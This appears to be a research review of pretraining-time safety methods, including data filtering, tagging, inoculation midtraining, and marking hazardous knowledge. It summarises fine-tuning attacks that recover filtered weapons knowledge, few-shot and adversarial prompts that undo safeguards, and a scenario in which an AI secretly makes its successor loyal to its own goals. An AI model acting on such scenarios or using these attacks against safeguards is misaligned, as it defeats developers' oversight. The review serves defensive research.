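100,000 tokens is about 75,000 words, the length of a novel. The unlearning method, RMU, scrambles the finished model's internal representation of the subject. Suppression, which Glarou and Jaggi propose, uses some of the removed documents during pretraining. Every 50 steps, it takes one step that trains the model to assign those documents a lower probability. Its effect lasted 20 times as long as that of filtering alone. But if the classifier wrongly flags a harmless document, suppression may reduce the model's knowledge of the subject, whereas filtering alone would only leave the document out.

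Rathi and Radford ran a similar test at 1.8 billion parameters. Compared with RMU, document filtering withstood 1.5 times as many tokens and token removal withstood 13 times as many. Token removal therefore lasted almost nine times as long as document filtering, compared with a little over twice as long in Glarou and Jaggi's test.

The gap between 100,000 tokens and 305 million is probably due largely to what the researchers measured. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their vocabulary and layout, without learning many facts. O'Brien and colleagues tested factual knowledge. Their models were also larger, and their target was much narrower than medicine. Exam questions better indicate whether a model could help someone make a weapon, although answering them is still very different from doing laboratory work.

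Even the longer attack took only about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, and O'Brien and colleagues admit that anyone who can manage 100 steps could run a few thousand more at little extra cost. They expect the main obstacle to be getting good training data. WMDP's datasets and questions cost over \$200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material would be harder to collect.

### What if the missing text is in the prompt?

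A model pretrained on filtered data can still use the removed information when it appears in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude write 1,000 biothreat questions based on the abstracts of scientific papers, and the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. An AI agent with a search tool could therefore look up much of what the filter removed. The researchers point out that the model may then add little, since the person could run the search without it.

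Models with circuit breaking did badly on the questions even when given the abstract, and adding circuit breaking to a filtered model gave the broadest protection of anything the team tried. But no combination of defences worked when a model was fine-tuned and then asked questions with the abstract attached.

This weakness can be useful to a developer that keeps its weights private. O'Brien and colleagues suggest connecting the model to a database of sensitive papers only for trusted users. A vaccine researcher could then get proper help from the same model that the public uses.

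### Removing examples of bad conduct

An early approach was to reduce a model's toxicity after it had learned from toxic text. In *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), further pretraining on selected text made models less likely to produce toxic language unprompted, but some prompts could still elicit it. Later researchers tried removing toxic text before pretraining.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) removed most discussion of AI from the training text of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, along with stories about evil machines such as HAL 9000. Their keyword lists flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data. They then gave the model thousands of short scenarios, each with one aligned and one misaligned option. In one, an AI designing its successor can make the successor follow the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals.

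The unfiltered model picked the misaligned option 45% of the time and the filtered model 31%. On a second set of scenarios, drawn from textbooks, the figures were 40% and 22%. After post-training, the filtered model averaged 48% on seven ability tests, compared with 49% for the unfiltered model.

Choosing at random would give 50%, so the unfiltered model had only a weak preference for good conduct, and the filter seems to have strengthened it. But the scenario figures were measured before post-training, and choosing between two written options differs greatly from acting. The filter also removed accounts of well-behaved AI systems. Keeping all the text and adding invented documents about such systems worked much better, reducing misaligned choices to 9% on the first set.

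Filtering did little to stop models from helping with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues tested two chat models with 1.7 billion parameters from Maini and colleagues, who had filtered toxic and harmful text from one model's training data. The filtered model was only slightly harder to corrupt by fine-tuning, and much easier to corrupt with a few-shot attack, in which the prompt includes examples of harmful requests and obliging answers.

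Toxicity filters also remove text that isn't toxic. O'Brien and colleagues cite several 2021 studies on cultural bias in such filtering, including Xu and colleagues' *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*. A classifier trained on text that mentions a minority group mainly in insults may flag a support forum for that group, and one trained on standard English may label a dialect as abuse. The language model is then trained on less writing by and about these people. Experts can make the problem worse if none of them knows the dialect they are labelling.

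Removing flagged text may also make models less capable. In a 2023 study, Longpre and colleagues found that removing toxic text made models worse at recognising toxicity and at answering questions in most subject areas.

### When toxic text makes a model easier to correct

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, deliberately added abusive text to the training data. They pretrained 1-billion-parameter models on about 20 billion tokens of C4, a cleaned web corpus, and mixed in posts from 4chan, a forum notorious for abuse. The share of 4chan text ranged from 0 to 25%, while the amount of clean text stayed the same. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic and used an automatic tool to score the toxicity of the output from 0 to 100. The table gives the scores on ToxiGen, one of the two prompt sets they used.

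| Correction after pretraining | Toxicity, clean text only | Toxicity, 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Prompt asking for respectful output | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| SFT | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Without correction, the model whose pretraining data included 4chan was more toxic than the clean model. When both models had the same correction, the 4chan model was less toxic, whichever correction was used. The difference on ToxiGen was largest with steering, which shifts a model's internal activity away from toxicity as it generates text. Strong steering made both models noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text, so weak steering is the fairer comparison. On ToxiGen, the 4chan model with weak steering was less toxic than the clean model with strong steering, and it predicted ordinary text much better.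 On the second set of prompts, it was more toxic, scoring 20.1 against 13.3, but the 4chan model was still less toxic when both models had the same correction.

The benefit peaked at 10 to 15% 4chan data and shrank above that. This is a very large share, and the best amount for a bigger model could be quite different.

Li and colleagues explain the result by the way models store concepts. Researchers can often match a concept to a direction in a model's internal activity. There are more concepts than dimensions, so the directions overlap, and pushing on one also moves others. The paper defines the entanglement of concept $i$ as

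$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

where $v_i$ is the direction for concept $i$, scaled to length 1. An entanglement of 0 means that the concept has a direction to itself, and 1 means that it shares its direction entirely with another concept. In a tiny test model, a rare concept became much less entangled as the researchers added more examples of it. If toxicity behaves in the same way, a model that has seen plenty of it can lose it with less damage to everything else.

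The evidence from the larger models is weaker. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect toxic text from the models' internal activity. The classifiers were only about one percentage point more accurate in a model trained with 25% 4chan text.

Tice and colleagues found a similar pattern with text about misaligned AI. Adding documents about AI systems behaving badly raised the share of misaligned choices from 45% to 51% before post-training. After the same post-training, however, the model trained with these documents made fewer misaligned choices than the one trained on ordinary web text.

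### Do these findings conflict?

Removing flagged text can limit what a model knows, but it mostly doesn't prevent behaviour such as insulting someone or agreeing to a harmful request. O'Brien and colleagues propose that filtering works against knowledge because precise facts come from a small number of documents. A model that has never seen a laboratory procedure can't easily reconstruct it. Insulting someone or agreeing to a harmful request takes no special knowledge, so deleting the worst examples leaves the ability largely intact. It may also leave the model with a poorer idea of what it should avoid.

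Rathi and Radford's refusal experiment gives this some support. They trained their filtered models to refuse medical questions and answer everything else. The model trained with token removal refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing other questions notably more often. They attribute this to the model only having to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. That wouldn't work for toxicity, because most words in a toxic sentence also appear in harmless ones. The same model was poor at telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer couldn't easily teach it to discuss one and refuse the other.

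Knowledge and conduct partly overlap. When Rathi and Radford removed whole medical documents, the model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones, so a knowledge filter can also interfere with later training. Removing discussion of AI improved conduct in Tice and colleagues' scenarios, at least before post-training. This may be because a model learns how an "AI assistant" is supposed to act from a fairly small body of text, which makes such conduct resemble a fact more than rudeness does.

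No team has filtered knowledge and conduct from the same corpus and given the resulting models the same post-training. Until someone does, a developer has good reason to filter out weapons knowledge, but should test how a toxicity filter affects the finished assistant before relying on it.

### How much expert time did the filters use?

None of these teams reported expert hours. The table estimates them where the number of human judgements is known.

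| | Human judgement behind the filter or test | Estimated hours |
|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 24,453 papers selected by experts for an earlier benchmark | Up to 2,040, at 5 minutes each |
| Chen and colleagues | A manual check of some flagged text | Unknown |
| Rathi and Radford | Choosing settings by inspection; machines wrote the labels | Probably few |
| Glarou and Jaggi | None described | Unknown |
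| Tice and colleagues | None described; the filter used keyword lists | Unknown |
| Li and colleagues | 8,960 existing toxicity labels, used to study the models | 150, at 1 minute each |

The figure for *Deep Ignorance* is probably too high. At \$90 an hour, the whole \$200,000 spent on WMDP would have paid for about 2,200 hours of expert time, and it also had to cover the exam questions and material on other hazards. Experts may have chosen many of the papers by topic without reading them closely.

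Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder instead of expert labels. This tool splits a model's internal activity into features that people can often name. Claude picked out the medical features, and the team labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them, or activated at least one and was next to a token already labelled as medical. They trained the classifier on 8.2 million tokens labelled this way, which would take an expert about 430 hours just to read. This was possible because medicine is a familiar subject with many recognisable features. A small model may have no clear feature for a rare weapons technique or for subtle deception.

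Rathi and Radford also trained token classifiers on labels that Claude had given to whole documents or sentences, and the resulting filters were only slightly worse. An expert could therefore spend five minutes on a document, give it one label instead of marking every word, and still help train a filter that removes individual tokens.

The quality of the labels matters more. When Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some of their classifier's decisions, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. Lowering the threshold can make up for a poor classifier, but it makes the model worse at everything else. Better labels from experts might avoid this trade-off, but nobody has yet pretrained the same model once with a filter trained on expert labels and once with a filter trained on machine labels to measure how much each hour of expert labelling helps.

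## Is it better to mark bad text than to remove it?

A developer that can identify bad text can mark it instead of deleting it. In conditional pretraining, software puts a "good" or "bad" tag before each passage, and the model trains on all of them. When the finished model writes, the developer supplies the "good" tag.

In the most direct comparison so far, marking bad text prevented bad behaviour better overall than removing it did, although the models were tiny. Dangerous knowledge is a harder case, because marking leaves it in the model.

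### How the tags work

The developer splits each document into segments, usually sentences, or lines if the document is computer code. A classifier or a set of rules gives each segment $x^i$ a score $R(x^i)$, with higher scores for better text. Segments that score at least $t$ get a good tag and the rest get a bad one. Part of a travel forum might end up like this:

> GOOD The museum opens at nine. BAD Only a moron would queue before then. GOOD The café next door serves breakfast from seven.

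Each tag is a single token added to the model's vocabulary. Training is ordinary next-token prediction on the tagged text. For a document with $n$ segments, where $c^i$ is the tag on segment $x^i$, training maximises

$$\mathcal{L}_{cond} = \log \pi(c^1, x^1, c^2, x^2, \dots, c^n, x^n)$$

The model learns to produce insults after the bad tag just as it learns to produce opening hours after the good one, because this formula doesn't penalise bad text. To generate text, the developer starts with the good tag and sets the probability of the bad tag to zero.

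### What a model might gain from bad text

An ordinary model has to guess from the context what kind of text it is continuing. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, write this guess out as a formula. With only good and bad text to choose between, the probability that the next token is $w$ is

$$P(w) = P(\text{good})\,P(w \mid \text{good}) + P(\text{bad})\,P(w \mid \text{bad})$$

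Every probability here also depends on the text so far. $P(\text{good})$ and $P(\text{bad})$ are the model's estimates of whether the text is good or bad, and whoever writes the prompt can change them. A few insults in the prompt raise $P(\text{bad})$, which makes further insults more likely. In principle, a tag that marks the text as good or bad in advance makes these estimates unnecessary.

Filtering prepares a model less well for hostile prompts than tagging does. A model trained only on polite text has few examples of how a polite writer continues after an insult. Keeping bad sentences and tagging them individually should provide some, because good sentences often follow bad ones in the same document, as in the travel forum.

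Marking also wastes less text. In the earlier example of a corpus with rare harmful documents, the filter deleted 11 harmless documents for every harmful one. With tags, the model would still learn from those harmless documents, though it would be less inclined to write about their subjects after a good tag. Marking doesn't help with harmful documents that the classifier misses, because they get a good tag and the model learns to imitate them.

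### The 2023 comparison

*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi et al., 2023) compared six ways of training on the same text. Each model had 124 million parameters, the same as OpenAI's smallest GPT-2 model from 2019, and trained on 3.32 billion tokens. The Llama 3 corpus was about 4,500 times larger, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

There were three tasks, each with an automatic scorer:

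- **Toxicity.** Detoxify, a classifier for online comments, estimated the probability that each sentence was toxic.
- **Personal data.** Scrubadub, a detection tool, counted email addresses, phone numbers and similar items by pattern matching, and used a language-processing model to find names.
- **Code style.** A program called pycodestyle counted violations of PEP 8, the style guide for the Python programming language.

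Korbak and colleagues used 1.95 million documents from the Pile, a public text collection, for the first two tasks and 1.5 million Python files for the third. Tags worked much better on individual sentences than on whole documents. In the toxicity task, a sentence counted as good only if Detoxify's estimated probability that it was toxic was 0.00056 or less, so "bad" covered a lot of text that no reader would call abusive.

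The filtering method dropped documents whose average sentence score was below a threshold, then repeated the remaining text until the model had trained on the full number of tokens. Two other methods used offline RL weighting, which counts each passage more or less according to its score.

The last method was unlikelihood training, which trains normally on good segments and pushes down the probability of every token in bad ones:

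$$\mathcal{L}_{UL} = \sum_{i:\,R(x^i)>t} \log \pi(x^i \mid x^{<i}) + \alpha \sum_{i:\,R(x^i)\le t}\;\sum_j \log\big(1-\pi(x^i_j \mid x^{<i}, x^i_{<j})\big)$$

Here $x^i_j$ is token $j$ of segment $i$, and $\alpha$ sets how much the bad segments count. Most words in an insult are harmless, so the penalty also falls on words the model needs.

To measure behaviour, the team had each model write 4,096 short texts without a prompt and scored them with the same tool used on the training data. The average toxicity score was 0.0141 after plain training and 0.0011 with tags, a thirteenfold reduction. Tagging had the lowest score on toxicity and personal data. Filtering was best on code style and did well on the other tasks. The two weighting methods were only slightly better than plain training. Unlikelihood training reduced toxicity a lot but helped little with the other tasks.

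Using Detoxify both to tag the training data and to score the model's outputs makes every method that uses its scores look better than it is. If Detoxify misses a coded insult, the insult gets a good tag in training and a good score in the test. Fresh human ratings of the samples would have exposed this, but the paper reports none.

The table shows how well the models did after further training on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. Each score is an average over eight tests.

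| Method | Treatment of bad text | GLUE, toxicity models | GLUE, personal-data models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | Same as other text | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| Tags | Marked | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| Filtering | Removed with the whole document | 71.0 | 71.4 |
| Unlikelihood | Made less probable | 68.8 | 72.9 |
| Advantage-weighted regression | Counted less | 66.0 | 72.7 |
| Reward-weighted regression | Counted less | 58.2 | 70.1 |

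A model with no pretraining scored 53.4, so reward weighting in the toxicity task lost most of the benefit of pretraining. Tagging barely lowered GLUE scores. The tagged models were also slightly better than the plain ones at predicting the last word of a passage, though their writing was less varied.

How much filtering harmed a model's capabilities depended on the measure. Korbak and colleagues also compared each model's predictions with those of a much larger OpenAI model, GPT-3 for ordinary text and Codex for code. On personal data and code, filtering moved the predictions further away than any other method. However, of the models trained with scores, only the filtered one matched plain training on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, when given 100 attempts at each problem. Tagging did no better there than either weighting method. For code style, then, filtering produced both the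 cleanest output and the best problem-solving of the methods that used scores.

### Resistance to hostile prompts

Korbak and colleagues next had InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, write prompts intended to make the models misbehave. They used the prompts that worked best as examples for the next round, and ran the attack for ten rounds.

Tagged and filtered models were generally the most robust. On toxicity and personal data, the tagged model's average score stayed up to ten times lower than the plain model's, even after the last round. Unlikelihood training was by far the most robust method on toxicity but the least robust on personal data.

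Some attacks were more successful than the averages suggest. Responses to the worst toxicity prompt had average scores of 0.96 for the plain model, 0.16 for the tagged model and 0.008 for the unlikelihood model. On personal data, a list of invented email addresses scored 0.058 with the tagged model, compared with 0.036 for the plain model's worst prompt, so a patient attacker could do at least as well against the tagged model as against the plain one. Scores were still rising after ten rounds for every method that used feedback.

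### Does it matter when the tags begin?

The team also tested whether the scores had to be there from the start. They took plain models that had finished 50% or 90% of their training and used scores only for the rest, trying each method in turn. No late start matched tagging throughout on any of the three tasks. The personal-data results were:

| When training used scores | Tokens scored by machine | Detected items per character |
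|---|---|---|
| Throughout | 3.32 billion | 0.0013 |
| Last half | 1.66 billion | 0.0018 |
| Last tenth | About 0.3 billion | 0.0023 |

The paper's text gives 3.3 billion tokens for the last row, evidently a misprint. Korbak and colleagues describe early tagging as two to three times more effective than the shortest late run, but the ratio of these scores is 1.8. Even in the best model's output, the detection tool flagged an item about every 770 characters. Most of these were probably not private details, because the tool also counted the names of places and organisations.

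The difference was larger under attack. On personal data, the model tagged throughout took ten rounds of hostile prompts to reach the score that a late-trained model reached after one.

Part of the late models' trouble with tags was temporary. Adding two new tokens to a trained model made it worse for about the first 100 million tokens of further training, which is a third of the shortest run. Korbak and colleagues partly allowed for this by comparing early tagging with the best late method.

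The late runs also differed from normal post-training. They continued on the same web text or code, without demonstrations or conversations. They also took up a larger share of training than fine-tuning did in contemporary projects, where it was less than 2%. The experiment tests when to start using scores on a corpus, which is a narrower question than whether to align a model in pretraining or post-training.

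### How many human judgements did this take?

Korbak and colleagues conclude that alignment is "closely tied to the quantity of human feedback" a model receives, but the only quantity they varied was the number of tokens scored by a machine.

*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025), which used the same classifier, reports that Detoxify was trained on nearly 2 million comments labelled by people. Labelling them would take about 5,500 hours at ten seconds a comment, with one reader each. Korbak and colleagues avoided that work by downloading the classifier. Every toxicity run relied on those labels, whether it used scores throughout training or only at the end. The model tagged throughout was trained on about ten times as many scored tokens as the model tagged for the shortest period at the end, but this required no extra human labelling.

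The experiment supports running a good classifier over the whole corpus if a team already has one, because the extra cost is computing. It offers little guidance to a team deciding how to spend its next hour of expert time. No run used fewer labels, so it can't show how good a classifier has to be before tagging works. Experts could judge 12,000 documents in 1,000 hours, a tiny fraction of the number of labels used to train Detoxify. The Google Ads results suggest that a narrow rule may need far fewer labels than toxicity does, but nobody has tested that with tags.

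The other two tasks provide even less evidence about labels. The style checker, pycodestyle, needs none because programmers have already written the rules down. Scrubadub also works mostly by rules, apart from its name finder, which presumably learned from annotated text. Such rules suit faults that are visible on the surface, but experts have no comparable tool for finding deception or subtly bad medical advice.

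The comparison leaves out RLHF. Korbak and colleagues tried fine-tuning with reinforcement learning but didn't include those runs because the results couldn't compete with supervised fine-tuning. The method may be weak in such small models, or the settings may have been poor, and readers can't tell which without published figures. Even a successful run would have used Detoxify to grade the model's outputs, without new human judgements. The people who labelled Detoxify's data had read online comments, not the pretraining corpus or the models' outputs.

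A fair test would give two teams the same number of expert hours. One would label corpus text and tag the corpus, and the other would compare outputs and run RLHF. People who had worked for neither team would then judge the finished models.

### Tags in larger models

*Alignment Pretraining Shows Promise*, a forum post, describes a two-year lull in academic work on the subject after Korbak and colleagues' paper. In industry, Google put similar tags on part of the training data for its PaLM 2 models in 2023, with good results on toxicity.

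Li and colleagues ran a partial replication alongside their 4chan experiments, using 1-billion-parameter models and two tagging methods that Prabhumoye and colleagues proposed in 2023. One adds a numerical toxicity score to the text, and the other adds a sentence such as "This is a non-toxic post". The toxicity scores use the same scale as before, and a lower prediction loss means the model predicts ordinary text better.

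| | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text, no tags | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| Numerical tag | 22.0 | 28.3 | 2.71 |
| Tag in words | 19.0 | 30.1 | 2.73 |
| SFT | 39.3 | 28.0 | 2.68 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 |
| 10% 4chan text, weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |

Tags cut toxicity by about half on ToxiGen but hardly at all on RealToxicityPrompts, where SFT did as well or better. The SFT and DPO data were general-purpose, so those methods weren't aimed at toxicity as the tags were. The 4chan model with weak steering beat both kinds of tag on every measure. However, Li and colleagues seem to have tagged only the clean corpus, which contained little toxic text. Tagging the 4chan text would have been a more interesting test.

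Some tags require no labelling. Gao and colleagues put each document's web address in front of its text and trained models with 600 million to 8 billion parameters. When they supplied Wikipedia's address at generation, a 1.6-billion-parameter model wrote several times less toxic text than a standard model given no address. They measured toxicity with Detoxify, which they had not used in training, so this finding avoids the circularity in Korbak and colleagues' test.

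A model can come to depend on its tags. Gao and colleagues trained a model with addresses on every document, and it averaged 50.3% on ten ability tests when used without them, compared with 55.7% for their standard model. Leaving the addresses off for the last 10% of training raised the average to 56.7%, the score a standard model reached with 50% more data. Korbak and colleagues had taken a smaller precaution, leaving 1% of sentences untagged.

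The gain in learning speed depends on how detailed the tags are and has little to do with what they mean. Random strings worked as well as web addresses, as long as documents from the same site shared a string. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that web addresses sped up learning while quality scores and topic labels did not. *Beyond URLs* (2025) then got the same speed-up from quality scores by making them finer. A plain good or bad tag is about as coarse as a tag can be, so it will probably give a developer control but not faster learning.

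Tagging training text can also harm a model that is later used without tags. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) trained models on artificial languages and found that tagging made them worse at inferring the kind of text from a short prompt. The disadvantage disappeared with longer prompts.

### More than two tags

Tagging text as good or bad commits the developer to one definition of "good" before pretraining starts. If the experts later change the rule, the developer has to score the corpus and train the model again.

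Castillo and colleagues tried to avoid this by replacing the two tags with 844 descriptive features. A language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, first filtered out the poor features. A sparse autoencoder, the tool Rathi and Radford used to find medical tokens, then detected which features were present in each stretch of text. The new model receives the features through a separate channel that prompt text can't overwrite. After training, a user describes the wanted behaviour in a sentence, and software translates it into features. An expert could in principle decide what to steer towards after seeing how the model behaves.

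The team steered a new 3-billion-parameter model towards particular concepts and had automated attackers add text to the prompt to undo the steering. Under one attack, the model kept 92% of its original concept score, while Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a stronger model steered by an ordinary instruction, kept 26%. Pythia, an older model of similar size that the team fine-tuned on the same steering conversations, is a more informative comparison. It kept 85% under that attack, so adding the steering training late worked nearly as well. But against an attacker trained by reinforcement learning, Pythia lost 21 of 47 concepts, while the new model lost 2 of 37.

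These concepts came from a general benchmark, so the results don't show that the method can steer a model towards honesty. An attacker who can write directly into the model's internals could also remove most of the steering.

Labelling the text took only 5 to 10% of the project's computing because the team reused the same 54 billion tokens many times. Without the repetition, they estimate, it would have taken about half as much computing as the pretraining itself. Gao and colleagues asked an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to write a topic for each document, which took about as much computing as pretraining their 1.6-billion-parameter model. Korbak and colleagues had argued that scoring would take little computing because the scorer can be much smaller than the model in training. That is true when a small classifier scores text for a large model, but neither of these projects used a small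 classifier or trained a large model.

Tags can also act as a warning during generation. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) describes a version of tagging, also from the Safety Pretraining project, that scatters a warning token through harmful text. The software then drops any draft in which the model predicts that the token is likely to come next.

### Can a mark contain bad behaviour?

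*How to Control an LLM's Behavior (why my P(DOOM) went down)*, a 2023 forum post, drew a hopeful conclusion from Korbak and colleagues' results ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe). The argument depends on the assumption that tagging would work in larger models and for more abstract behaviour than swearing.

*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence by testing whether a mark can contain bad behaviour that a developer can't remove from its post-training data. During midtraining, a stage between pretraining and post-training, the team trained a 120-billion-parameter model on 300 million tokens of machine-written documents. The documents described a "quarantine" mode, marked by a new token, in which AI systems may misbehave. The team then fine-tuned the model on dangerous financial, medical and sports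 advice with the token present, and tested it with the token absent.

The model gave risky advice in 21% of cases, compared with 49% for a model without the midtraining. On other tests for misaligned behaviour, the rates were 17% and 41%. The midtrained model still picked up harmless habits from the same data, such as answering in German.

The special token didn't fully contain the risky advice. Telling the model in ordinary words, without the token, that it was in "quarantine mode" brought the rate back up to 51%. The same method didn't work reliably in a 30-billion-parameter model and had mixed results at 550 billion. Adding more documents eventually increased the rate of risky advice, which was 38% with 1.8 billion tokens. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the model may learn from the examples of misconduct without retaining the condition attached to them.

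Inoculation prompting takes far fewer resources than midtraining and did at least as well in the supervised experiments. It adds an instruction during fine-tuning that the model is an assistant that gives harmful advice, then leaves the instruction out afterwards. Midtraining was more consistent in one of the reinforcement learning experiments, but these results don't justify spending scarce expert hours on it first.

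### Marking dangerous knowledge

For dangerous knowledge, marking has a different purpose from filtering. The model keeps the knowledge and learns when to withhold it.

In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) continued pretraining finished chat models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on 5,000 documents from the collection of expert-selected papers that *Deep Ignorance* used. They identified hazardous sentences with a keyword-based score and marked them with a special token. They then fine-tuned the models to answer dangerous questions when the token was present and to refuse them when it was absent. The table shows the results for the main 14-billion-parameter model without the token.

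| | Biothreat questions answered correctly | Average on general tests |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 79.2% | 79.7% |
| Refusal training alone | 1.9% | 47.9% |
| Unlearning with RMU | 22.9% | 72.7% |
| Marking, then fine-tuning | 17.9% | 74.2% |

Refusals count as wrong answers, so scores can fall below the 25% expected from guessing. Refusal training alone made the model also refuse many harmless questions. Training it to give the dangerous answers when the token was present largely prevented this.

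Most of the benefit seems to come from the fine-tuning. On a combined measure of safety and usefulness, where 1 is perfect, the full method scored 0.83, and it still scored 0.70 without the marks in the papers.

Lee and colleagues also varied how many of the practice answers were correct, from 30% to 100%. Models that had learned more of the dangerous material were better at refusing only the dangerous questions, with a correlation of 0.54 across 24 runs. This supports the idea that a model has to learn a subject to recognise its boundaries. But Rathi and Radford's token-filtered models learned to refuse medical questions without having much medical knowledge. Lee and colleagues didn't include a filtered model in their comparison, and they introduced their marks after the models had learned the material. Nobody has tested their method from the start of pretraining.

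Their method also depends on the developer keeping the weights private. A user who types the token into a prompt gains nothing, but anyone with the weights could insert it where it takes effect, or fine-tune the refusals away. A developer that plans to release a model's weights therefore has a stronger reason to filter. One that serves the model only through its own software can consider marking, and would then need experts mainly to decide which sentences to mark. Lee and colleagues used keywords to make that decision.

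## Can a score be used as a weight on existing text?

Filtering and tagging both turn a score into a yes or a no, so a sentence that narrowly fails the test is treated the same as the worst one in the corpus. Offline RL weighting keeps the score as a number. The model trains on all the text, but good passages count for more than bad ones. This has worked fairly well after pretraining, on collections of responses. It did poorly on toxicity and personal data in pretraining, probably in part because many of the weights hardly differed.

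### Reinforcement learning without new text

Reinforcement learning trains a model to earn a high score, or reward. RLHF is one form of it and needs fresh responses throughout training. Offline reinforcement learning uses a fixed collection of text instead. The developer scores each passage and trains the model to favour the kind that scored well. For a language model, this can be next-token prediction with each passage's loss multiplied by a weight based on its score.

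Reward-weighted regression sets the multiplier from the score alone. Training maximises

$$\mathcal{L}_{RWR} = \sum_i \exp\big(R(x^i)/\beta\big)\,\log \pi(x^i \mid x^{<i})$$

where $x^i$ is a passage, $R(x^i)$ is its score, and $x^{<i}$ is the text before it. The developer chooses $\beta$, a positive number that sets how much the scores matter. If one passage scores $\beta$ points more than another, it counts about 2.7 times as much.

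Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, subtracted an expected score first:

$$\text{weight} = \exp\big((R - V)/\beta\big)$$

Here $V$ is a forecast of the score based on the context, and the system learns to make this forecast during training. The difference $R - V$ is the advantage. A civil reply in a hostile forum thread scores above its forecast, so it gets more weight than an equally civil sentence in a cookbook. If $V$ were the same everywhere, subtracting it would multiply all the weights by the same factor and leave their proportions unchanged.

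The forecast made a large difference in simulated robot control. On one running task, the average return was 9,136 with advantage weighting and 1,400 with reward weighting, although the two methods also differed in how much old data they reused. When Peng and colleagues removed only the forecast from their method, performance dropped noticeably.

Filtering gives each text a weight of 0 or 1, and plain pretraining gives every text a weight of 1. Reward weighting lies between the two. With a very large $\beta$, it is almost the same as plain pretraining, and with a very small $\beta$, only the highest-scoring text has any influence.

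### How many passages still count?

Heavy weights can waste most of a dataset. A common measure is the effective sample size,

$$n_{eff} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of passage $i$. Ten equal weights give 10, and one large weight among nine zeros gives 1.

Suppose nine passages score 0, one scores 1, and $\beta$ is 0.25. The nine each have a weight of 1, and the tenth has a weight of $e^4$, or about 54.6. The weights add up to 63.6 and their squares to about 2,990, so the ten passages count as $63.6^2/2{,}990$, or about 1.35, equally weighted passages. The model learns almost entirely from the tenth passage, including its quirks.

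The result is very different when bad text is rare. The table compares the two cases, both with a one-point gap between good and bad text.

| $\beta$ | One good, nine bad: ten passages count as | Weight on the good one | One bad, nine good: ten passages count as | Weight on the bad one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.35 | 86% | 9.04 | 0.2% |
| 1 | 8.4 | 23% | 9.6 | 3.9% |
| 10 | 9.99 | 11% | 9.99 | 9.1% |

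When most text is good, a small $\beta$ wastes little, because it discards only the bad passage. A large $\beta$ discards nothing, but it barely reduces the bad passage's weight. At $\beta = 10$, the bad passage has 9.1% of the weight, compared with 10% without scoring.

### Why did weighting do poorly in pretraining?

Korbak and colleagues did not test why weighting barely improved on plain pretraining, but their published settings rule out one explanation and support two others.

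In the toxicity task, scores ran from 0 for clean text to −1 for text that was certainly toxic, and the reward-weighted run used $\beta = 1$. The most abusive sentence therefore counted 37% as much as a clean one. Even a model that copied the weighted text perfectly would produce at least 37% of the original toxicity, by Detoxify's scores. Tags reduced toxicity to about 8% of the original level.

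The weights were even closer together for personal data. A 100-character sentence with three detected items scored −0.03, and with $\beta = 10$ its weight was 0.997, so that run was almost the same as plain pretraining. The code-style run used the same $\beta$ and had similarly tiny scores. However, near-equal weights can't fully explain the poor results, because advantage weighting also did poorly on personal data with $\beta = 0.1$, which would give the same sentence a weight of 0.74 if the forecast were 0.

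A small effective sample size does not explain the results of the reward-weighted runs. Every weight in the toxicity task is between 0.37 and 1, so the effective number of sentences is at least 79% of the actual number, however the toxicity is distributed. In the other two tasks it was almost 100%.

A simpler explanation for the loss of ability in the toxicity runs may be batch size, the amount of text the model processes between updates. Korbak and colleagues tuned it separately for each method. Both weighted toxicity runs, the ones that did so badly on GLUE, used batches 16 times as large as plain pretraining did, so they made one sixteenth as many updates on the same text. The personal-data runs used the same batch size as plain pretraining, and their GLUE scores were close to normal. Nobody has tested this explanation, but rerunning the toxicity models with small batches would take little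 compute.

It is also unclear why the team chose such a mild $\beta$ for toxicity. At $\beta = 0.1$, a certainly toxic sentence would have had about 1/22,000 the weight of a clean one, which is close to deleting it. The team chose $\beta$ based on both the samples' toxicity and how closely the model's predictions matched GPT-3's, so it may have tried smaller values and found them worse overall.

Researchers have tested explanations more directly in robot control. *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) compared advantage weighting with a method that pushes actions directly towards higher predicted reward while staying near the data. The second method did as well or better in 15 of 16 settings. On the smallest dataset for one maze task, strong weighting caused severe overfitting, which is consistent with having too few effective samples.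 That shortage seems unlikely in Korbak and colleagues' weighted runs, which used mild weights and billions of tokens.

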